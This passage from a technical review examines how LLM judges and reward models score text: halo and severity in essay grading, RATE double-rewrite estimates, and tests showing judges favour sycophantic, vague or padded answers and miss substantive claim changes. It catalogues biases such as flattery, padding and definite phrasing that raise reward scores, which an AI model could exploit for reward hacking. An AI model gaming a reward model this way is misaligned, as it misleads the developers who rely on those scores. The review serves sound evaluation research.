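Eckes and Jin are more optimistic. They use a version of the Rasch model that separates raters who apply each criterion at its own level of difficulty from those who apply one general standard to all of them. They treat similar scores on criteria of very different difficulty as evidence of illusory halo. In one of their two datasets, the method flagged three of 12 human raters. But the extended model fitted no better than the ordinary one, and it can't easily detect halo when all criteria are about equally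 difficult.

### Severity and repeated scoring

The judges differed more in severity than in halo. On ENEM's 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points higher than the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, because subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change correlations, and so doesn't create halo either.

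A constant offset would also cancel out in a reward model trained on pairs, where only differences matter, but it causes serious errors wherever scores have a pass mark. At a mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed under the human reference but failed under Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average offset with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. A model update can also change severity. Scores fell by 133 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

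Repeating the scoring did not help with any of this. Sunkavalli measured how repeatable the average of $k$ scores from one judge is as

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repetition}}/k}.$$

Nine judges reached .80 with a single score, and the other three reached it with two scores. Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting of 0.7.

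Across the panel, averaging three scores would cut the variance due to repetition from 1,877 to 626. It would not change the variance due to judges' severity (4,048) or to their disagreements over particular essays (3,471). Even with three scores averaged, the best judge's agreement with a trained rater exceeded the two trained raters' agreement with each other on only one of four ASAP sets.

### A separate call for each criterion

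Sunkavalli also tested whether scoring each competency in a separate call reduces halo. Six of the cheaper judges rescored 125 ENEM essays this way. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six judges. This test was exploratory too, and it did not include the larger Claude models, which had less halo to begin with.

Lower halo doesn't necessarily mean more accurate scores. When each score comes from a separate call, a single misreading of the essay no longer affects all five, so the scores correlate less even if each is as inaccurate as before. The paper does not report whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones.

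Other evidence confirms that scoring criteria together changes the verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared separate and joint verdicts on medical conversations, using up to ten yes-or-no criteria for each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but at least one verdict changed in 64% of conversations. Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time. On general instruction-following, with only three criteria and a five-point scale, separate and joint scores matched 70% of the time. The comparison uses the separate verdicts as its standard, so it does not establish that they are more accurate.

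Rao and Callison-Burch tested accuracy directly in September 2026. Three newer judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored nine sets of human-rated material both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once. Of the 27 differences in accuracy between the two methods, only four were clearly distinguishable from zero. Whole-rubric scoring was more accurate for Luna and Gemini on the ELLIPSE essays, by 5.9 and 6.1 points. It was less accurate for Luna on answers to everyday questions (by 5.3 points) and for Gemini on HelpSteer2 (by 4.5 points). Only the two gains on essays remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons.

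Those gains may come more from less severe scoring than from telling criteria apart better. All three judges scored the essays too low, and Luna and Gemini became less harsh when they saw the whole rubric. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. Rao and Callison-Burch did not measure halo, so their results don't contradict Sunkavalli's, but they do show that a developer can't assume separate calls will improve accuracy. Separate calls needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini.

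### From essays to helpfulness and honesty

Halo can improve accuracy when criteria usually go together. If a judge can barely detect willingness to communicate, its general impression of the essay may be a better guide, as it was for GPT-4.1. Relying on a general impression fails when criteria conflict, as honesty and agreeableness do when a user is wrong. Essays contain few such conflicts, so low halo on essays is weak evidence that a judge would handle them well.

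Matching human raters is also a modest standard. The trained raters' residual halo reached .59 in the joint analysis, and in chat data such as HelpSteer2, human ratings of correctness and helpfulness are entangled. A judge could have no more halo than those annotators and still be unable to separate correctness from helpfulness.

One of the criteria for scoring summaries in SummEval is consistency with the source article, which is closer to honesty than most essay traits are. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the SummEval scores of eight human raters and 17 small open-weight judges. They did not measure halo, because they examined the size of the residuals but not the correlations between them. For consistency, 75% of the summaries had residuals above the judges' overall median, compared with 51% above the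 humans' own median. For coherence, the share was higher for humans (57%) than for judges (35%).

The judges' consistency scores were thus unusually far from what each summary's general quality would predict. The judges may have been responding to factual errors separately from general quality, as they should when scoring consistency. They may also have often misjudged the facts or disagreed about them.

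## Rewriting one attribute at a time to see what moves the score

An auditor can test whether a judge's consistency scores respond to factual errors by putting an error into a summary and scoring it again, as Hu and colleagues did with GPT-3.5. Residuals can't show this. Psychologists disagree about how much weight to give such an experiment because they disagree about what validity is.

### Correlation or cause

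For Cronbach and Meehl, a test measures a construct if its correlations fit the theory of that construct. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores.

When attributes vary together, a score can correlate with an attribute it doesn't measure. Suppose that every honest response in an audit is long and every dishonest one is short. The score from a program that only counts words would correlate almost perfectly with honesty, and no correlation within those responses could reveal the problem. An auditor could reveal it by replacing a true claim with a false one of the same length. The score would stay the same, which shows that the program doesn't measure honesty.

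On the causal view, validity doesn't depend on the sample either. A ruler still measures length when all the rods are identical, even though its readings can't correlate with anything. Similarly, the experts in SummEval agreed only weakly on fluency, but most systems scored close to 5, so the weak agreement doesn't show that the experts couldn't recognise bad grammar.

However, the definition doesn't require the attribute to be the only cause. A judge whose honesty score falls when a response contains a lie and rises when it contains a compliment still satisfies both conditions. An auditor therefore also needs a causal version of discriminant validity, which Hu and colleagues' invariance tests checked. Most of the experiments below also check for invariance. Edits that should change the verdict test whether the score responds to honesty at all.

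An auditor can edit a response and have the reward model score both versions as often as necessary. Exams don't allow a comparable experiment, because nobody can make a student more anxious, keep everything else about that student the same, and repeat the exam. Even with a reward model, though, it is hard to make an edit that changes only one attribute.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, have a language model do the editing and then correct for its side effects. Let $W=1$ if a response has the attribute in question, such as a positive tone, and $W=0$ if it doesn't. They want to know the average treatment effect of the attribute on the reward $R$:

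$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of one response that are identical except for the attribute.

The naive estimate of an attribute's effect on reward is the average reward of responses that have the attribute minus the average reward of those that don't. This estimate includes the effect of everything else that differs between the two groups. If negative reviews tend to contain more typos, for example, part of the apparent effect of a positive tone will be an effect of spelling.

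One improvement is to ask a language model to reverse the attribute and change nothing else, then compare the reward model's scores for the original and the rewrite. But language models also make unrequested corrections. GPT-4o fixed typos, for example, so the difference in scores still includes the effect of spelling.

RATE adds another step. The model rewrites its own rewrite to restore the attribute, and the analyst compares the two rewrites and ignores the original's score. Both now have the rewriter's clean spelling. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ for a rewrite of response $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$. Leaving out the prompt, the estimated effect for response $i$ is

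$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)) & \text{if } w_i=1,\\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)) & \text{if } w_i=0. \end{cases}$$

The average of $\delta_i$ over all responses is the estimate of the ATE.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. The table shows a reward model's scores for two reviews, the first with typos in 30% of its words:

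| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

For these two reviews, the naive estimate of the effect of starting with a vowel is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, or −1.0 on average. RATE gives 0 and −0.1, or −0.05 on average. Over the whole dataset, the errors of the two simpler methods grew as the team added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

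Side effects other than typos also cancel. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the second review start with a vowel, and the next rewrite begins "My ex-girlfriend". The girlfriend is an ex in both rewrites, so that change can't explain a difference in their scores.

In another test, the team used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. They selected film reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. As the correlation strengthened, the naive estimate of length's effect grew, although the classifier should respond only to sentiment. RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

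### When the side effects don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. They divide a response into the target attribute $W$, features $Z$ that the rewriter never changes, and features $\xi$ that it might change, such as spelling. The rewriter's effect on $\xi$ must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute. The reward must also be a sum of two separate parts:

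$$R = R_{W,Z}(X,W,Z) + R_{\xi}(X,\xi).$$

Let $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ be the changeable features after the first and second rewrites. For a response that starts with the attribute, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

$$R_{W,Z}(X,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(X,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(X,\xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(X,\xi')].$$

The last two terms are equal under the first assumption, so they cancel and leave only the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient conditions, to show that the method can work at all, and don't argue that real rewrites always satisfy them.

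One of the published RATE samples probably violates the first assumption. The response lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. When told to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o changed this to "is unable to". The reward fell from .107 to .039, then rose to .109 when the next rewrite made the response positive again. RATE counts the whole .070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment, but the negative version also reverses the factual claim. More rewriting would not help, because the reversal appears every time the rewriter makes the response negative.

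The second assumption fails if features interact. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for a confident tone, but only in text without typos, and all the original responses have typos. Tone then has no effect on the originals, but RATE compares two clean rewrites and gives an effect of one point. It measures the effect in text that the rewriter would produce, which may be more relevant to an audit of chatbot responses, since they rarely contain typos.

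Comparing the original's score with the double rewrite's gives a partial check on side effects. Both have the same value of the attribute, so a systematic difference means the rewriter changed something else. Reber and colleagues found such a difference when they rewrote chatbot responses for sentiment. But the check can't detect a side effect that the second rewrite undoes. The criminal justice response and its double rewrite easily pass the check, with scores of .107 and .109.

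### How much length bias is left

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models of the time. The naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the familiar "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to fix several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. RATE estimated a smaller improvement than the naive comparison did, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

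Eight randomly sampled answers in the paper's appendix, all from a dataset of plain-language explanations called ELI5, show where the difference comes from. GPT-4o made each answer longer or shorter, then rewrote the result to reverse the change in length. Between the original and the first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by .019 on average. Between the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher in only five cases, and the average difference is .002. One short answer began without capital letters. GPT-4o cleaned it up while lengthening it, and the answer's score rose from .117 to .155. Shortening the clean version lowered the score only to .147, so most of the gain had come from something other than length. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the size of the bias, but they make the explanation plausible.

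A small effect of length still wouldn't show that a reward model ignores padding. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, which is impossible to do literally. GPT-4o can lengthen an answer by repeating itself or by adding information, and a reward model might score the two quite differently. Reber and colleagues accept that changing the instruction changes the attribute being tested, so an auditor who cares about padding should ask for padding. Trying several instructions is affordable, since two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews cost the team about $60.

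### Flattery, fluff and fog

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to test five features that people often complain about in chatbot responses: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It used 100 queries for each feature. The sycophancy queries each expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote its answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove the feature.

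Four reward models scored the last two versions, and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded) chose between them. Three people also voted on each pair. Online workers judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness because those queries required technical knowledge.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for humans. They had little preference either way on jargon, choosing the version with more of it 47.5% of the time, whereas the annotators disliked it and chose that version only 20.9% of the time. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and the annotators chose it about as often.

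Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how much the two versions in each pair differed on the feature and correlated this difference with the choices. The average correlation was +.36 for model choices and −.12 for human choices. They suggest that the models exaggerate patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one response was a list, annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The training data is a plausible source of the models' preferences, but it's unclear from the sample whether annotators liked the lists themselves or the more thorough answers that often come as lists.

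The judges deviated most from human preferences on length and vagueness, but they also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for humans. The reward models, which were trained on human preferences, chose it slightly less often than humans did.

The human votes on sycophancy are a weak standard for individual pairs, however. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, which gave 74.1%. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and would score

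$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 75\%.$$

The majority's choice on any one pair was therefore close to random, so no evaluator could match it reliably. The reward models' 40.6% disagreement on sycophancy is weak evidence against them.

The gap between the judges' 75–85% and the humans' 50% is more informative, because it compares overall tendencies. People are probably divided about mild flattery, while these judges consistently preferred it. Careless voting would also produce an even split and chance-level agreement, so it could have hidden a human preference for flattery. But workers recruited the same way agreed more on structure (80.7%) and jargon (77.3%), and everyone had to justify their choices in writing.

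### Did the edit change only one thing?

Something besides flattery may have influenced the judges' preference, because the paper's example of a sycophantic rewrite also loses content. The original answer, to a question about the health benefits of exercise, refers to research showing several benefits. The sycophantic version praises the user for asking and marvels at how well exercise fits with good health, but it mentions neither research nor any particular benefit.

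The judges chose the sycophantic version despite its lack of content, but they also tended to choose vague responses over specific ones. A judge that preferred the sycophantic answer about exercise could therefore have been responding to the flattery, the vagueness or both.

The vagueness test has a similar problem. In the paper's main example of a failure, the specific answer is written in ordinary paragraphs, while the vague one is a series of labelled points, such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications". The rewriting instruction makes this format more likely because it calls for brief mentions of many aspects of the topic. The reward models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time in the structure test, so some of their apparent preference for vague answers could be due to the list format.

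Rewriting twice doesn't remove these confounds. GPT-4o makes the response emptier when it adds flattery and may restore the content when it removes the flattery, which violates RATE's first assumption. The appendix also prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but if the team used that instruction, the versions meant to be unstructured could still contain lists.

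Psychologists test for such problems with a manipulation check. Before using the pairs, an auditor could ask people who don't know the purpose of the edits to rate both versions on the target attribute and on several others, such as specificity and structure. Counting the factual claims in each version would have caught the problem in the exercise example. The auditor would keep only pairs in which the target attribute changed clearly and the others hardly did.

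Simple flattery is easier to test without a rewriter, by adding the same complimentary sentence to the start of each response. This makes the response slightly longer, so a good comparison is the same response with a neutral sentence of equal length added instead. Adding a sentence doesn't work for testing agreement with a user who is wrong, because changing the response from disagreeing to agreeing also changes it from true to false.

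### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which means adding edited examples to the training data. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model on the new pair, with the original chosen response still marked as better. They needed only 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature.

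Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Feature | Change in how often the model chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
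| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models had chosen the exaggerated version no more often than humans did, so there was no excess to remove. Retraining made them choose it even less often, and their disagreement with humans rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Scores on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed.

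The new pairs may encourage this overcorrection. The feature always appears in the worse response, so the model can learn to treat a list or a compliment as a sign of a bad answer. To teach the model that the feature doesn't matter, developers could also use an equal number of pairs in which they add it only to the *chosen* response. Even if the reward model then ignores the feature on edited pairs, it may still fail when another model trains against it.

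### Adding a feature and taking it away

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five features in advance, so their method could not discover others. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the features. Given two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, the language model suggests features that might explain the difference. An editing model then adds each suggested feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passes if adding it raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

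Requiring both results guards against a rewriter that improves every text it edits. With such a rewriter, adding the feature will seem to work, but removing it will also raise the reward, so the suggestion will fail.

Even after the explainer was trained on the results of such tests, only 38% to 48% of its suggestions passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer used. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, 25% would pass by chance. Without this training, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's suggestions passed, and only 19% to 23% of features chosen from a fixed list did.

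He and colleagues also asked a separate judge to work out from each suggestion which response had scored higher. The judge was right 82% to 92% of the time, so most suggestions described a real difference between the two responses, in the right direction. But fewer than half described something that reliably changed the reward when the editor added or removed it. This is the distinction between correlation and cause that Borsboom and colleagues had in mind. Some true causes may also have failed the editing test because the edits were poor.

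Passing in both directions doesn't guarantee a clean edit either. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the suggested feature was answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response seemed to accept that cattle have wings, then said they could not naturally fly. The editor added a plain statement at the start that cattle cannot fly, and the reward rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But this edit also gave the response a clear and correct answer, which it had lacked. The higher-scoring response already said that cattle can't fly. The editor moved that statement after the explanation, and the reward fell from 7.06 to 5.75. A direct opening probably does affect this model's reward, but the 1.3-point fall is a better estimate of its effect than the 2.7-point rise.

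The imbalance is even larger for a prompt asking whether a MacBook has three or four legs. The lower-scoring response says four. Adding a description of the laptop's physical structure to it raised the reward by 5.73, while removing the description from the higher-scoring response lowered the reward by only 0.69. The added description very likely corrected the mistake. An auditor could use such imbalances to decide which edits to read by hand.

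He and colleagues checked their edits by having two language models rate them from 1 to 10 on whether the changes were minimal and well targeted. The average scores were 9.2 to 9.6, but one of the models, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits. The cattle example comes from the same evaluation, so high average scores don't rule out changes of substance.

The explainer also found biases that nobody had specified. He and colleagues looked for features that passed both tests on pairs where a reward model disagreed with human preferences. For one reward model, these included padding, repeating the user's own details, polished wording, and more definite phrasing, such as "you should expect" instead of "you can expect". They then retrained three reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had one of the suspect features, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary preference data. Unlike Bharadwaj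 and colleagues, they included a control: the same reward models retrained on the same total amount of ordinary data only. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of resistance to superficial features:

| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary data only | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
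| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data also produced more than half of each improvement, so that share can't be credited to the edited pairs. On JudgeBiasBench, the edited pairs accounted for most of the gain for FsfairX and RM-Mistral. Skywork, the strongest of the three at the start, gained little from either kind of data. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench's sycophancy questions fell from 79.5% to 77.1%.

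## Does the judge notice when the substance changes?

A judge can pass every test for flattery, padding or formatting bias by never changing its score, so an auditor also needs edits that change the substance, as Hu and colleagues made when they damaged summaries. An experiment published in August 2026 tested seven judges with both kinds of edit. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that left the substance alone, but changed their verdict after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the substance.

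### Invariance and sensitivity

Let $J(x)$ be a judge's verdict on text $x$, and $Tx$ the text after an edit. Invariance, $S$, is the probability that the verdict survives an edit that preserves the construct. Sensitivity, $R$, is the probability that the verdict changes after a small edit that alters the construct:

$$S = P\big[J(Tx) = J(x)\big] \text{ for preserving edits}, \qquad R = P\big[J(Tx) \neq J(x)\big] \text{ for altering edits}.$$

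| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 1 | 0 |
| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin between two verdicts | .5 | .5 |
| Ideal | 1 | 1 |

The first three judges are useless because their verdicts are exactly as likely to change after a cosmetic edit as after a substantive one ($S + R = 1$). Averaging $S$ and $R$ would hide what is wrong with a judge. Two judges can both average .65, but one with $S = .95$ and $R = .35$ misses most substantive changes, while one with $S = .65$ and $R = .65$ often changes its verdict after a cosmetic edit.

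When judges give grades, comparing their $R$ also depends on the chosen cut-off at which a difference in grades counts as a different verdict. Suppose judge A has $S = .75$ and $R = .55$ at a low cut-off, and $S = .92$ and $R = .25$ at a high one. Judge B has $S = .80$ and $R = .60$ at the low cut-off, and $S = .95$ and $R = .40$ at the high one. B has the higher $S$ and $R$ at either cut-off, but if A normally runs with the low one and B with the high one, A will look more sensitive. The researchers therefore tried a range of cut-offs for each judge and compared the judges' sensitivity where $S$ was at least .90, which they call matched invariance.

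### Editing scientific claims

The construct was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. In the invented sentence "In dry weather, the coating may slow rust on some steel bridges," changing "some" to "all" widens the claim's scope. Deleting "may" or "in dry weather" strengthens the claim's commitment without changing which bridges it covers. The cosmetic edits changed only the formatting, the register or the order of clauses.

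One family of language models wrote the edits for sentences from four domains. A model from a second family checked that the facts were the same and that only the intended feature had changed. The judges came from still other families, so no model family assessed its own work.

Three human annotators decided whether each edit made the claim stronger. They saw both sentences in random order, next to the evidence, without knowing which one was the edit. On average, any two annotators agreed on 85.2% of the 478 pairs. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 substantive edits and 96 of the 190 cosmetic ones.

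The human step mattered because models were poor at this task. In an earlier version of the experiment, the checking model had to confirm that each edit made the claim go further. It rejected all 12 edits that strengthened commitment, each time detecting the change but classing it as unimportant. Testing only the edits that a model accepted would have made the judges look more sensitive than they are.

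Most of the excluded cosmetic edits were meant only to make a sentence longer. The writing model kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Even after a filter removed these phrases, the annotators disagreed about whether a more precise description changes the claim. The researchers excluded both kinds of lengthening edit, so the .945 is not evidence that the judges ignore padding.

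### How often the verdict changed

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .917 | .561 | .629 | .500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | .906 | .447 | .474 | .423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | .968 | .408 | .474 | .349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | .958 | .309 | .405 | .223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | .906 | .245 | .362 | .140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | .979 | .168 | .239 | .107 |
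| Llama 4 Scout | .979 | .093 | .095 | .092 |
| Average | .945 | .319 | .383 | .262 |

All seven models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest current ones may do much better. The matching is also approximate. GLM-4.7 Flash had only two usable cut-offs, and its $R$ of .168 comes from a stricter setting than Claude Haiku's .561. Each $S$ is based on only 96 edits, so a value of .91 has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

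Some of the measured sensitivity is probably noise. Claude Haiku gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, even at temperature 0. Verdicts changed after 5.5% of cosmetic edits, and presumably at least that share changed by chance after substantive edits. That leaves about 26 of the 32 percentage points as a response to changes in substance.

The judges also had a harder task than the annotators, because they graded each version separately while the annotators compared the two side by side. No people graded the sentences separately, so it's unclear how much of the judges' low sensitivity comes from the task itself. Seeing both versions might not have helped, though. The checking model saw both and recorded a broader claim for only 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits.

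### Is overclaiming one construct or two?

The judges changed their verdicts more often after scope edits (.383) than after strength edits (.262). The gap of .121 (95% interval .052 to .189) is positive for all seven judges, although it is only .003 for Llama 4 Scout.

| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
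| One observation restated as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |

If overclaiming were a single quantity, and a judge's verdict depended on how much of it a sentence contained, equally large scope and strength edits should change the verdict equally often. The researchers ruled out two simple explanations for the gap between them. Annotators agreed almost equally well on both kinds of edit (.898 for scope and .889 for strength), so the strength edits were not less clear. Both kinds also changed sentence length by about 5%. The gap therefore suggests that a judge can track how much a claim covers without tracking how firmly the claim is stated. An auditor who tested DeepSeek V4 Flash with scope edits alone would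 get .362 and miss the lower figure of .140 for strength edits.

However, nobody measured how much each edit exaggerated the claim. Changing "some" to "all" may exaggerate it more than deleting "may" does, in which case a single construct would produce the same gap. The effects of scope and strength edits also overlap, since removing a condition changed more verdicts than two of the four scope edits did. A different grouping of the seven edits, which the researchers tried afterwards, explained 50% of the variation between them, compared with 40% for scope and strength.

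Campbell and Fiske would ask whether these sensitivities vary independently. Across the seven judges in the table, the two sensitivities correlate at .91, so judges that catch one kind of overclaiming tend to catch the other. With so few judges, the 95% interval runs from about .5 to .99, but the correlation favours a single underlying ability.

An intervention that moved scope and strength in opposite directions would be much better evidence for two constructs. The researchers predict that telling a model to be accurate will make it claim less broadly but also drop its hedges, because hedges sound uncertain. They have not run this experiment, but their conclusion presents the opposite effects as a finding. The gap is a good reason to report the two sensitivities separately, but only moderate evidence that they belong to different constructs.

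### Labels that surface features can predict

Insensitive judges could still agree well with a benchmark if its labels were partly predictable from surface features. To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the text of the responses, without the prompts. One used only length, another used counts of things like line breaks, digits and hedging words, and a third used short sequences of characters. The table shows how often the best classifier picked the preferred response in a pair, where guessing would succeed 50% of the time:

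| Benchmark | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The researchers say this range of 55% to 67% covers five public datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings instead of pairs and has no comparable figure. "Surface" is also slightly too strong, because sequences of three to five characters include many short words. The patterns are mostly specific to each benchmark. In the two cases where a classifier trained on one dataset could be tested on another, its accuracy was equivalent to only about 55% and 58%.

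RM-Bench does best because it includes every response in three styles, so style barely predicts which answer is right. A dataset from an overlapping group of researchers is at the other extreme, because its labels only recorded how each response had been generated. The classifiers reached 99.6% on it, so a judge could agree with the labels almost perfectly without assessing the claims.

In RewardBench, the preferred response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter response gives 59.7% accuracy. Training data tends to lean the other way. In the preference data that *RRM* (2024) examines, the chosen response is longer about 60% of the time. *RRM* suggests that RewardBench required preferred responses to be no longer than rejected ones, and that this reversed the length bias instead of removing it. But this rule can't have applied to the whole benchmark, since the preferred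 response is still longer in 40.3% of pairs.

The way *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) assembled its pairs offers a better explanation. Its mathematics pairs, for example, set reference answers written by people against wrong answers from a model. According to *Foundational Autoraters* (2024), the preferred answer is longer in 6.5% of these pairs and 79.1% of the ordinary chat pairs. It is longer in 29.6% of the harder chat pairs, 35.7% of the coding pairs and 41.9% of the safety pairs. If few pairs tie in length, choosing the longer answer for ordinary chat and the shorter one everywhere else would be right about 70% of the time. Correcting for one overall length preference would miss most of this pattern.

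### Why a large audit found almost no verbosity bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench, the last of which has objectively correct answers. On MT-Bench, they measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. The correlation was below .011 for every judge, which seems hard to reconcile with the human votes on the same benchmark, which surface features predict 67.4% of the time.

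The audit tested judges and the classifiers tested labels, but the two results still constrain each other. The judges agreed with the human votes on 83% of pairs on average, leaving out human ties. If their disagreements had nothing to do with surface features, a judge would match the surface classifier on about

$$.674 \times .83 + .326 \times .17 = 61\%$$

of pairs. To bring this down to 50%, nearly all the disagreements would have to fall on pairs where the classifier had matched the human vote. It is therefore unlikely that the judges' verdicts are unrelated to everything the classifier uses.

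They could still be unrelated to length. The 67.4% is for the best classifier, which may have relied on formatting or vocabulary, and the audit's correlation doesn't measure those. The correlation could also be misleadingly low. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which reverses the sign of the length difference. If they pooled the two orders without reversing the verdict, any real effect would cancel out, and their published definition doesn't specify whether they did this. Applying the same formula to the human votes would be an easy check. If it also gave about .01 for the humans, either their votes don't follow length in the way the formula measures, or the formula can't detect that they do. A much higher figure for the humans would suggest that the judges rely less on length.

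Even a clear correlation with length would not prove a bias, as the RATE results showed.

In the same audit, Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability on MT-Bench (.992), yet its share of verdicts for the response in one position was 19 percentage points from an even split. This resembles the constant judge, since a fixed preference for one position is perfectly repeatable. GPT-4o and the much newer GPT-5.4 had almost the same chance-corrected agreement with MT-Bench's human votes (.451 and .457), but their agreement with the correct answers on JudgeBench was .309 and .606. A developer who validated judges only against the human votes would have missed that improvement.

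### Earlier measurements of sensitivity

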